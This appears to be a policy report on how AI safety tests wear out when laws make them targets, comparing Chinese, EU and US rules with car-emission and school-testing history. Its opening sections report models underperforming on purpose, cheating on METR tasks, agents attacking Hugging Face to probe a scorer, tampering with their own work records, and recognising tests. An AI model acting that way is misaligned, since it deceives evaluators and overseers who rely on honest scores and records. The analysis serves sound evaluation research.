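The check failed on small models. When researchers told Llama-3-8B to underperform, it mostly chose answers by their position in the list. If the right answers are spread evenly across positions, this gives about the same score as guessing. Reordering the answers can expose this habit, but a more capable model could imitate an honest one that doesn't know the answers. Adding random noise to a model may also help, since it has restored hidden abilities in some experiments.

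### Scores that nobody can read

A model can also get an inflated score by exploiting the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

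| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably makes the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, as with the coding agents that copied published fixes. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

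If a regulator treated a horizon above 40 hours as dangerous, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the usual rule and fail under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

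A month later, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

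Many of these agents were given tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they could pass only by deceiving the scorer. Faulty questions in a coding benchmark mostly make scores too low, but here they also gave persistent agents a reason to attack the test.

Some agents also tampered with the records of their own work because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached the answer. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the records it examined. This is worrying for a regulator because those records are normally the evidence for whether a model cheated. The percentage is approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the large volume of material.

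These problems can arise even when nobody wants a misleading score. In both cases OpenAI helped outsiders investigate, but the test results were still difficult or impossible to use.

### Which tests are most exposed

Researchers have mostly used existing benchmarks to measure whether models recognise that they are being tested. Comparisons with other kinds of test are largely inferences from the features that seem to let models recognise those benchmarks.

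| Kind of test | What researchers have measured | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions in a standard format | On a group of common benchmarks, three leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time when asked | Very exposed |
| Hidden questions in a familiar format | Format strongly affects recognition, but these studies don't compare secret questions with public ones | Nearly as exposed, since secrecy doesn't change the format |
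| Red-teaming by live experts | No direct measurement in these studies | Less exposed if the experts write naturally and vary their approach |
| Ordinary people doing real tasks | No direct measurement in these studies | Probably least exposed |

Nayan and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether models recognise tests by their format. When they used Devbunova's four combinations of purpose and format, some models that had been fairly good at recognising tests did no better than guessing. If a regulator replaces all the questions but keeps the multiple-choice layout, models can therefore no longer rely on memorised answers, but they still have the most obvious clue that they are being tested.

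When a model shows signs of recognising a test, such as mentioning one in its reasoning, live experts can rephrase the request or give it a more believable purpose. Red teams that use software to send thousands of prompts are much less able to adapt in this way. But live experts also ask for things that ordinary users rarely want, and requests from six chemists in one afternoon may make the test easier to recognise.

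Participants in an uplift study ask realistic questions because they are actually doing a task. To lower the measured uplift, a model would have to give many people subtly worse help for weeks without knowing which of their questions mattered. It also could not easily tamper with the score when staff examine physical samples. It might still recognise an unusual laboratory exercise that dozens of novices ask about, particularly if researchers have published the design.

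### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can reduce test recognition as well as measure it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated it, even in capable models. Testers can also take a real conversation, delete the last answer, and let the new model write its own. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that traces of the older model's style still affected whether models took a conversation for a test, even after nine messages were replaced.

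OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses simulated deployment to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. It still recommends traditional tests for rare dangers, which may hardly ever appear in real conversations. Safety laws are often about those dangers, so regulators can't rely on realistic traffic alone.

A legal requirement would probably make tests easier for models to recognise if it standardised the format. Every developer would get the same kind of prompt, and models could identify the test by the same layout that makes results comparable. Laws also lead to guidance, sample questions and compliance reports, which would end up in later models' training data. Feng and colleagues cite research suggesting that models refuse more when they have information about how evaluations work. No study here compares legally required tests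 with voluntary ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A law can also help by giving testers access they wouldn't otherwise get. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU code's examples of adequate access for outside evaluators include a model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and versions with the fewest safeguards. With this access, evaluators can look for signs that the model recognises the test and check whether suppressing that recognition changes the result. A regulator could also require tests to present each request in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark question and one that looks like ordinary use, and ask for both scores.

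Setting a maximum rate for mentions of testing would be a mistake, because a developer could meet it by training the model not to write them down. Montoya and colleagues' experiment shows that the behaviour can remain after the mentions disappear. METR praises OpenAI for not training against its models' written reasoning, and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it.

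## How rules in China, the EU and the US specify tests

A national standard in China sets pass marks and minimum numbers of questions. The European Union's code of practice names suitable kinds of test but sets no pass mark. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to check whether AI companies follow their own safety plans. The easiest way to tune toward a pass differs under each rule.

### China's three question banks

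*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the Chinese test. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly covers public AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but one of its stated uses is the registration of such services, which in practice works as an approval. Companies therefore have a strong reason to meet its numerical thresholds.

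The main text sets the requirements, and Appendix B gives reference methods for checking them. Under the main text, at least 90% of a model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others. Only the appendix gives percentages for refusals. It also gives the sizes of the question banks and samples.

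| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for checking by hand and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 95% refusal rate applies to a separate bank of at least 500 questions, not to the 2,000-question test, though press accounts sometimes merge these figures. A model could pass the 2,000-question test without refusing anything if at least 90% of its answers were harmless. Of the three marks, only the 90% is in the main text, so a company that showed in some other way that its model refuses extreme questions could argue that it had met the standard. An official who uses the appendix as a checklist might disagree.

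The third bank contains harmless questions, such as those about Chinese history, customs or health, so a model that passes the other two tests by refusing everything would fail this one. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards shouldn't help a company reach 90%.

A company still has a lot of freedom in building the question banks. The standard is addressed to service providers, so a provider can write its own questions, though government departments and outside test institutions can use the same methods. The largest bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the topics of the remaining 870. If its model gives acceptable answers to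 85% of the 1,130 questions and to 99% of 870 easy ones, the overall rate is 91%, and the model will probably pass.

Appendix B also calls for updates at least once a month, but it sets no minimum number of new questions, so replacing one question would seem to be enough. It also doesn't limit how often a company can repeat the test. If the bank is very large, a model that refuses 93% of the questions in it will pass about one in ten 300-question samples, so a company that draws five samples has a roughly 40% chance of passing at least once. A model that refuses 96% of the questions will fail a single test about 15% of the time.

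### Training on the question bank

Section 5.1 of the main text requires providers to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of its quality during training. For example, it suggests that they build a "safety risk test question bank" (questions that can make the model produce risky answers), use it to optimise the model, and then test the model again. Section 5.3 requires providers that discover safety problems while running their service to fix them promptly and improve the model, for instance through targeted fine-tuning.

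This is sensible advice for making a model safer, but no clause in the Chinese standard prevents a provider from using the same questions for training and for the assessment. The closest provisions have other purposes. Providers should store safety annotation data (examples that people have labelled for safety training) separately from other data, though the appendix treats this as optional. They must also train the model in a separate computing environment from the one where the finished model runs, to prevent data leaks and improper access. A provider could follow both rules and still train its model on all 500 questions that the model should refuse.

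Appendix B tells assessors to review the training records for measures such as optimising the model on a question bank and retesting it. An assessor who found evidence of such training might even count it in the company's favour.

The test is quite strict as long as nobody trains on it. A model passes a 300-question sample if it refuses at least 285 of the questions. A model that refuses 90% of the questions it should refuse, whether or not it has seen them before, would pass less than 1% of the time.

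Suppose the company instead trains a model on part of the bank. The model now refuses 99% of the questions it was trained on, but only 85% of new ones. If f is the share of the bank that it was trained on, the average refusal rate is:

0.99f + 0.85(1 − f)

This reaches 95% when f is about 0.71, or 357 of 500 questions. At that point the model passes slightly more than half the time. If it has trained on 83% of the bank, it passes about 95% of the time. But users mostly ask new questions, and the model complies with 15% of those it should refuse, three times the rate the pass mark seems to allow.

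The 90% mark on the larger bank is easier to reach by training on its questions. If a model gives acceptable answers to 99% of the questions it has seen and 85% of new ones, it reaches 90% once it has trained on about 36% of the bank.

The percentages for familiar and new questions are invented, and the real gap may be much smaller. An official could measure it by giving the model 300 questions the company had never seen. The model in this example would refuse about 255 of them, far below the 285 it needs. The standard could also require companies to keep the training and assessment banks apart and to have outsiders write some of the assessment questions.

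### How Chinese companies prepare

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that agencies prepare companies for the Chinese test. If companies pay for this help, the test is probably predictable enough to teach. But it is unclear from the report whether the agencies drill models on likely questions, which would mostly raise their scores, or help companies improve how the models handle a whole subject.

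In 2024 the Financial Times described a firm's months of "guessing and adjusting" to get a model approved in China. This was before the current standard, though the committee behind it had published an earlier technical document that February. The firm's difficulties suggest that officials relied at least partly on questions or judgements it couldn't see, since it would have had little to guess if it had written all the questions itself. If officials still use hidden questions or judgements, the Chinese test is harder to game than the text of the standard suggests.

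Researchers have also observed which questions Chinese models refuse. Frequent refusals on political topics are consistent with companies tuning their models to the test. But censorship laws, training data and companies' own caution could also cause these refusals, so the observations can't isolate the standard's influence.

None of this evidence compares one model's results on the company's own question bank with its results on fresh questions. It therefore shows that companies work hard to pass, but not how far a pass overstates the safety of their models.

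### The EU code's methods without a pass mark

The EU's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which are numerical measures of success. It strengthened the reporting duties instead, and said that readers should not expect such indicators in the final version.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires companies that sign it to conduct "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. It lists question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies only as examples. The only kind of test every signatory must include is open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do.

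"State of the art" means the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice, the methods that AI companies generally accept as best at the time. A company therefore can't defend a benchmark that has lost its value by pointing out that all its competitors still use it. In principle, the requirement keeps up with research without amendments to the code.

Evaluations must also have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test, and external validity means that it is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. To show internal validity, a company can use large samples, calculate whether a study could have detected an effect, and keep test data out of training. To help with this last step, the code mentions canary strings, unusual pieces of text that test authors put in their files so that developers can find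 those files and remove them from training data. The code gives these methods as examples of how to show validity and does not separately require them, but they come much closer to ruling out overlap between training and test questions than anything in the Chinese standard.

To address weak testing, the code also requires companies to try to bring out a model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools that the relevant misusers would have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers have reported. The reported practices include setting flexible limits on how much text a model can process in hacking tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

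For most risks and methods, the code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for preparing, running and analysing an evaluation. Around the end of 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers two to three weeks at most, which would fall short of that.

The duty to update reports is the requirement most relevant to how long a test stays useful. Each company must send the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying its decision to release a model. Samwald and colleagues list reasons for revising that report, including developments that "materially undermine the external validity" of earlier evaluations. So if researchers discovered that a hazard test's questions had leaked, a company that had relied on the test would have to reconsider its conclusion. For its most capable models, a company must also update the report at least every six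 months, with some exceptions, whereas the drafters recommended reviewing the code itself every two years.

### Where benchmark scores still count in the EU

Benchmark scores can help exempt a company from some of the code's duties. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model on a given risk, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If this holds for every risk, the company also doesn't have to send the six-monthly updates. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, so the reference model's score works as the maximum passing score.

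Suppose the reference model scores 62% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The new model could score 70% with good prompts, but the company uses poor ones and reports 61%. This would break the code, which requires the benchmark run to meet the same standard as other evaluations. There must also be no known difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk. But the AI Office would have to notice the poor prompts, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who would be most likely to notice them.

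The reference model may not have had a full assessment either. Any model that was on the market before the code appeared can serve as a reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Another exception applies when a company can't find qualified outside evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company can then proceed without them if it accounts for the added uncertainty. A small company may really be unable to find evaluators, but a large one could also use this exception by publishing an unattractive offer and waiting four weeks.

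The EU could have avoided some of these judgements by naming well-known benchmarks and setting scores for them, but such benchmarks mostly measure things other than the abilities and tendencies that the code lists as sources of risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six of them by those abilities and tendencies. They validated the model's classifications against a sample of 597 questions that people had labelled.

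On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. None of the six benchmarks had questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, which are central to the fear that people could lose control of an AI system.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. Three fifths of the questions came from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and almost any factual question can count as a test of whether a model makes things up. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and their sample contains no specialised tests of dangerous abilities, although their survey lists a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. Companies may therefore have tests for loss of control that the sample missed. Still, the study shows that a regulator who wrote the most familiar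 benchmarks into law would get many results about factual errors and none about some of the gravest risks.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI companies when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that a company that first becomes large enough after that date has 90 days to meet this requirement.

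The auditor's report must state whether the company complied with the framework rules, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. These reporting rules don't require the auditor to test a model. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists topics the framework must cover, including how the company assesses catastrophic risk and uses outside evaluators, but the company decides what it will do about each.

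This can reward modest promises. Suppose one company promises to run 500 public questions before each release, and does so. Another promises a large uplift study and six weeks of red-teaming, but cuts the red-teaming to four weeks to meet a deadline. An auditor would have to report that the second company broke its promise, even though it learned far more about its model. If penalties follow, the second company may promise less next year.

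A good auditor could reduce this problem by using the recommendations to criticise a weak framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining models' risks and the measures against them. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have long had such standards, but people agree much less on how to audit an AI company, so early audits may vary widely in depth.

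The company can redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It sends the redacted version to the state and must publish it along with a summary. The company must keep the full text for as long as it deploys a model and for five more years, but DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to see it. If the auditor concluded that a hazard test had leaked, the company might have a legitimate security reason to redact the details, and the state might never learn which test it was.

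Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring. But the company chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

California has started by regulating who may test AI systems, without requiring any company to take a test. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law a voluntary, flexible framework. The law provides for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and sets requirements for their expertise. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Companies might still volunteer for assessments because insurers or customers want to see a result, which could later turn the assessments into compliance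 targets.

An outside tester that depends on a company's credits and models can hardly be as independent as one with its own funds, even if it has no wish to please the company and nobody tries to influence it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits for AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR analysed the agents' records with a model from the same family as the agents. Few non-profit organisations could afford such an investigation without help.

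### Enforcement so far

The available enforcement record is too short to show how regulators will treat a doubtful test. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not request information, demand access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. Following the voluntary code doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act, and a company that rejects the code can try to show compliance another way.

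Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the audit duty doesn't begin until 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. In California, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Next Web reports that the state has until January 2028 to certify verification organisations.

China's standard has been in effect longer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid model development in China.

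These rules are also newer than the tests. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro less than five months after recommending it, so a benchmark could enter a company's framework and lose most of its value before an Illinois auditor first sees it.

### A named test or a flexible duty

The rules differ in what they name, how they judge the result and who chooses the questions.

| Rule | What it specifies | How it judges the result | Who chooses the questions |
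|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Question banks, with minimum sizes and samples | By pass marks | The provider can, within listed topics |
| EU code | Examples of methods and a required quality | The company decides whether the risks are acceptable and justifies this to the AI Office | The company and, in most cases, outside evaluators |
| Illinois law | A yearly audit against the company's own framework | The auditor reports whether the company complied | The company, through its framework |
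| California's SB 813 | Requirements for verification organisations | By voluntary outside assessment | Presumably the verification organisation |

Under the Chinese, EU and Illinois rules, companies have a good deal of influence over the questions their models are tested on. China sets the most precise pass marks, but a provider that writes its own question bank can make the questions easier until its model passes. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the Chinese standard.

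The main argument for flexible wording is that a rule can outlast any particular test. A law that named a benchmark in 2024 might still require it in 2027, long after the questions had leaked. A company with a duty to use the state of the art would have to replace the test. Flexible wording also suits models with different risks. A coding agent and a biology model need different tests, and a regulator may not know in advance which risks a new model will bring.

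Critics can reply that flexible wording lets developers choose easy tests. Suppose a company can defend five tests as state of the art, and an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, the model has an 83% chance of passing at least one. If the company ran all five and reported only the best result, the regulator would see a pass even though the company had learned that its model was probably unsafe.

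The EU code partly prevents this. A company must report all results relevant to understanding a model's risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. This makes it harder to hide a failed test, but a company can still choose a test because it expects the model to pass, and five samples reveal only obvious faults. If one question in ten is broken, five random samples will contain no broken question 59% of the time.

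Flexible duties are also harder to enforce. An official can easily show that a model refused 284 of 300 questions when it needed to refuse 285. Showing that a company's uplift study fell short of the state of the art could take months of argument among experts, many of whom work for AI companies or receive money from them. Even an honest company may not find out until after the release whether its tests were good enough.

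Both kinds of rule can suffer from legal misspecification, which means that a company can satisfy the words of a rule without achieving its purpose. This is Goodhart's law applied to legal texts. China's rule requires a certain percentage of acceptable answers and Illinois's requires a company to keep its promises, but a company could do either without having a safe model.

The EU has a similar problem in deciding which companies must follow its strictest rules. The AI Act means these rules for models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, but it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is one of them. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter wrote that this threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models. They had assumed that the rules would cover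 only about 5 to 15 companies. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will cover more companies whose models are no longer among the most advanced.

The code's drafters tried to limit misspecification by having signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that trained its model on a test would then struggle to argue that it had complied because no sentence expressly forbade it. This gives the AI Office a useful argument, but purposes are easier to dispute than numbers. The argument will work only if officials understand the tests well enough to recognise when a company is failing to serve a commitment's purpose.

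In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose a way to make flexible duties easier to check. They argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to stop development if they can't. Two such assumptions are that the test tasks are a good substitute for the real danger and that testers brought out the model's full ability. For a question bank, another would be that the model had not trained on the questions. A company would have to show its training records or results on fresh questions instead of just reporting 96%. Stopping development is a severe penalty, though, and Barnett and Thiergart believe developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well.

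In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe several levels of assurance, from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company. They warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, which is a serious objection to the yearly audits in Illinois. Continuous checks would cost more and require much deeper access, but they could reveal before the next annual report that a company had changed its model or started training on its test questions.

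A regulator can also combine a named test with a flexible duty. It might require every company to pass a short test on questions that the regulator writes and keeps, and let the company choose and justify the more expensive studies. The short test would be simple for officials to enforce, and a company that chose only easy studies would still face questions it hadn't picked.

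## How fast car and school tests wore out

European carmakers and American schools have worked for years toward test results required by a law or public authority. Researchers have compared those results with a second measure that nobody was preparing for. No AI rule has such a record yet. For cars, the second measure is the fuel that drivers actually burn, and for schools it is an exam without consequences. The gap between the two measures shows how quickly the required test became less informative, and whether what it was meant to measure improved anyway.

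### One laboratory cycle, 2001 to 2017

For most of this period the EU measured every new car's carbon dioxide emissions by running the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. Carmakers knew the whole pattern in advance, so this was a fixed-item test.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with real driving nearly every year. *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Cars from 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test, and cars from 2017 emitted 39% more. The ICCT's 2016 and 2017 editions had reported 42% for cars from 2015 and 2016, so differences of a few percentage points depend on which records the researchers included.

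Average official emissions fell 30% over those 16 years, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding back the gap between laboratory and road emissions gives roughly 184 and 165 grams, a fall of only 10%, so about two thirds of the official improvement occurred only in the laboratory.

The EU set binding targets with penalties in 2009, after about ten years of voluntary commitments. The test stayed the same, so the figures give some idea of what happens when a test becomes a compliance target. German drivers' records show that the gap between laboratory and road results grew from 7% for cars built in 2001 to 24% for those built in 2011, or 1.7 points a year. It then grew by 2.8 points a year, to 38% in 2016. The law can't explain all of this, because the gap was already growing under the voluntary system and sped up after 2007. New technology also contributed, such as systems that switch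 the engine off at traffic lights, which save more fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

Still, Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the gap to the way carmakers ran the test. Simulating a road in the laboratory requires a figure for the resistance the car meets from air and tyres, and carmakers submitted lower figures than independent testers measured. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than a third of the gap to these low figures, and another that attributes more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure.

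The gap for a particular model typically jumped when the carmaker redesigned it and then levelled off. The Volkswagen Passat's gap rose this way after redesigns in 2010 and 2014. The gaps for the Golf and the Opel Astra jumped around 2009, but the Škoda Octavia's caught up only after its 2013 redesign, so for several years the official figures understated some cars' emissions much more than their rivals'. By 2017 the gap was 24% for Honda and Mazda, compared with 37% for all makes. Two cars with the same official value of 120 grams could therefore emit about 149 and 164 grams on the road, so a regulator can't correct the official figures by adjusting them all by the same amount.

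After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Carmakers had met that year's target early and the next one was years away, so they were under less pressure. They may also have used up most of the available tricks or feared closer scrutiny. ICCT (2016) had forecast a gap of about 50% by 2020 if the test stayed the same. Even people who had measured the decay for years couldn't predict its speed well, so a calculated expiry date for an AI test may also be unreliable.

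### A new cycle and fuel monitors

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old test with a more realistic one. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) looked at German cars registered in 2018, when both tests were in use, in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*. Real-world CO2 emissions were 30% above official values from the old test and about 8% above those from the new one. This drop in the gap didn't require cleaner cars. According to ICCT's *From laboratory to road* series, the new test gives values that are on average 21% higher, which by itself would reduce a 30% gap to about 7%.

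The new test is also a fixed laboratory cycle, and an ICCT researcher warned in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that its loopholes could let the gap grow again. The gap has since grown, but slowly. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a device that records fuel use and distance, which provides a second series of data. The table leaves out plug-in hybrids.

| Cars from | Official test | Gap in German drivers' records | Gap in fuel monitors |
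|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 7% | |
| 2011 | Old | 24% | |
| 2016 | Old | 38% | |
| 2018 | New | 8% | |
| 2021 | New | about 11% | 18% |
| 2023 | New | 12% | 19% |

The first three rows come from Tietge and colleagues. Díaz and colleagues recalculated the old figures and got 4% for 2001 and 37% for 2016. In the German records, the new test has lost less than one point a year, and the gap seems to have stabilised in 2024.

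Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that ACEA, the carmakers' association, objected to an earlier ICCT study because drivers' records weren't fully representative. The objection was fair, but the monitors have since shown a larger gap. The German records come mostly from private motorists, and company cars usually have larger gaps.

The test has failed much more badly for plug-in hybrids, which can run on petrol or on a battery that the owner charges. Their official emissions value depends on an assumed share of distance driven on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on electricity. If the rules assume 80% electric driving, the official value is 30 grams. If owners actually drive only 20% of the distance on electricity, the real value is 120 grams. A bigger battery might raise the assumed share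 to 85% and lower the official value to about 23 grams, even if owners charge the car no more often.

The newest official monitoring data, which the European Environment Agency (2026) published on 3 September, cover about 9 million cars registered from 2021 to 2024. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), compares the last two years. From one year to the next, official emissions of new plug-in hybrids fell from 28 to 24 grams, while their real emissions rose from 138 to 145.

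In 2025 the EU corrected the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on electricity, and it plans another correction. T&E's *Still smoking* reports that longer electric ranges offset three quarters of the resulting rise in official emissions for upgraded models. Some of that offset may be a real improvement, but only if people plug in their cars.

Fuel monitors measure actual fuel use, so a carmaker can't prepare for them the way it prepares for a laboratory cycle. But the data arrive slowly, because garages read many of the devices during servicing and need the owner's consent. In the study by Díaz and colleagues, the data covered about 42% of the cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023. The figures for 2024 appeared in September 2026. If the results of an AI evaluation took that long, the developer might have replaced its model several times before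 they appeared.

### Volkswagen's recognition of a test

The CO2 gap could have grown without any cheating, but Volkswagen did cheat on tests for another pollutant, nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned on full emissions controls only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

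Those cars passed because their software detected the fixed test procedure, so their passes were practically worthless as evidence of nitrogen oxide emissions. The earliest American models with the software dated from 2009, so the deception lasted more than six years. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, used portable equipment to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while the third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within it.

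The EU has since added on-road tests for nitrogen oxides. On a real road, the driver steers and meets traffic, which makes the test much harder for software to recognise. Regulators face a similar problem when AI models recognise that they are being evaluated.

### The untested side of the car

Crash tests show what can happen when a test is accurate but narrow. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has no legal power, but carmakers care about its ratings because buyers read them. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2016, according to the institute, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

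That year the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all rated "good" on the driver's side. Only one would have earned "good" on the passenger side. Three would have been "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor". In the worst case, a Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's.

Drivers were better protected, so the driver-side ratings weren't false. Carmakers could also argue that every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. But a buyer who took "good" as a rating of the whole car would have been misled for four years.

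The institute began to rate the passenger side in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned "good". These were different kinds of car from the SUVs, so the two results don't measure how much carmakers improved, but they do suggest that many carmakers could protect both sides once the institute rated both. An AI regulator could copy the 2016 experiment cheaply. If a required refusal test is in English, the regulator could translate the requests into Portuguese and check whether the model still refuses.

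### School exams with and without stakes

School tests are the closest counterpart to an AI question set. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard, 1991) examined a large American school district that had replaced its standardised test. Schools felt pressure to do well, though the stakes were mild by later standards. In the last year of the old test, third-graders' average mathematics score was typical of pupils three months into fourth grade. The average fell by about half a school year in the first year of the new test, then returned to its old level within four years.

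Koretz and colleagues then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which their teachers no longer prepared them for. They scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when that test still counted. There was little sign that the pupils knew more mathematics than before. Switching tests had removed the score inflation at once, but schools had inflated their scores again in three or four years.

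In 1992, Kentucky introduced an exam that could bring schools cash rewards or penalties. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compares gains on that exam with gains on a national assessment that tests a sample of pupils and has no consequences for them or their schools. The gains below are in standard deviations.

| Subject | Years | Gain on Kentucky's exam | Gain on the national assessment |
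|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

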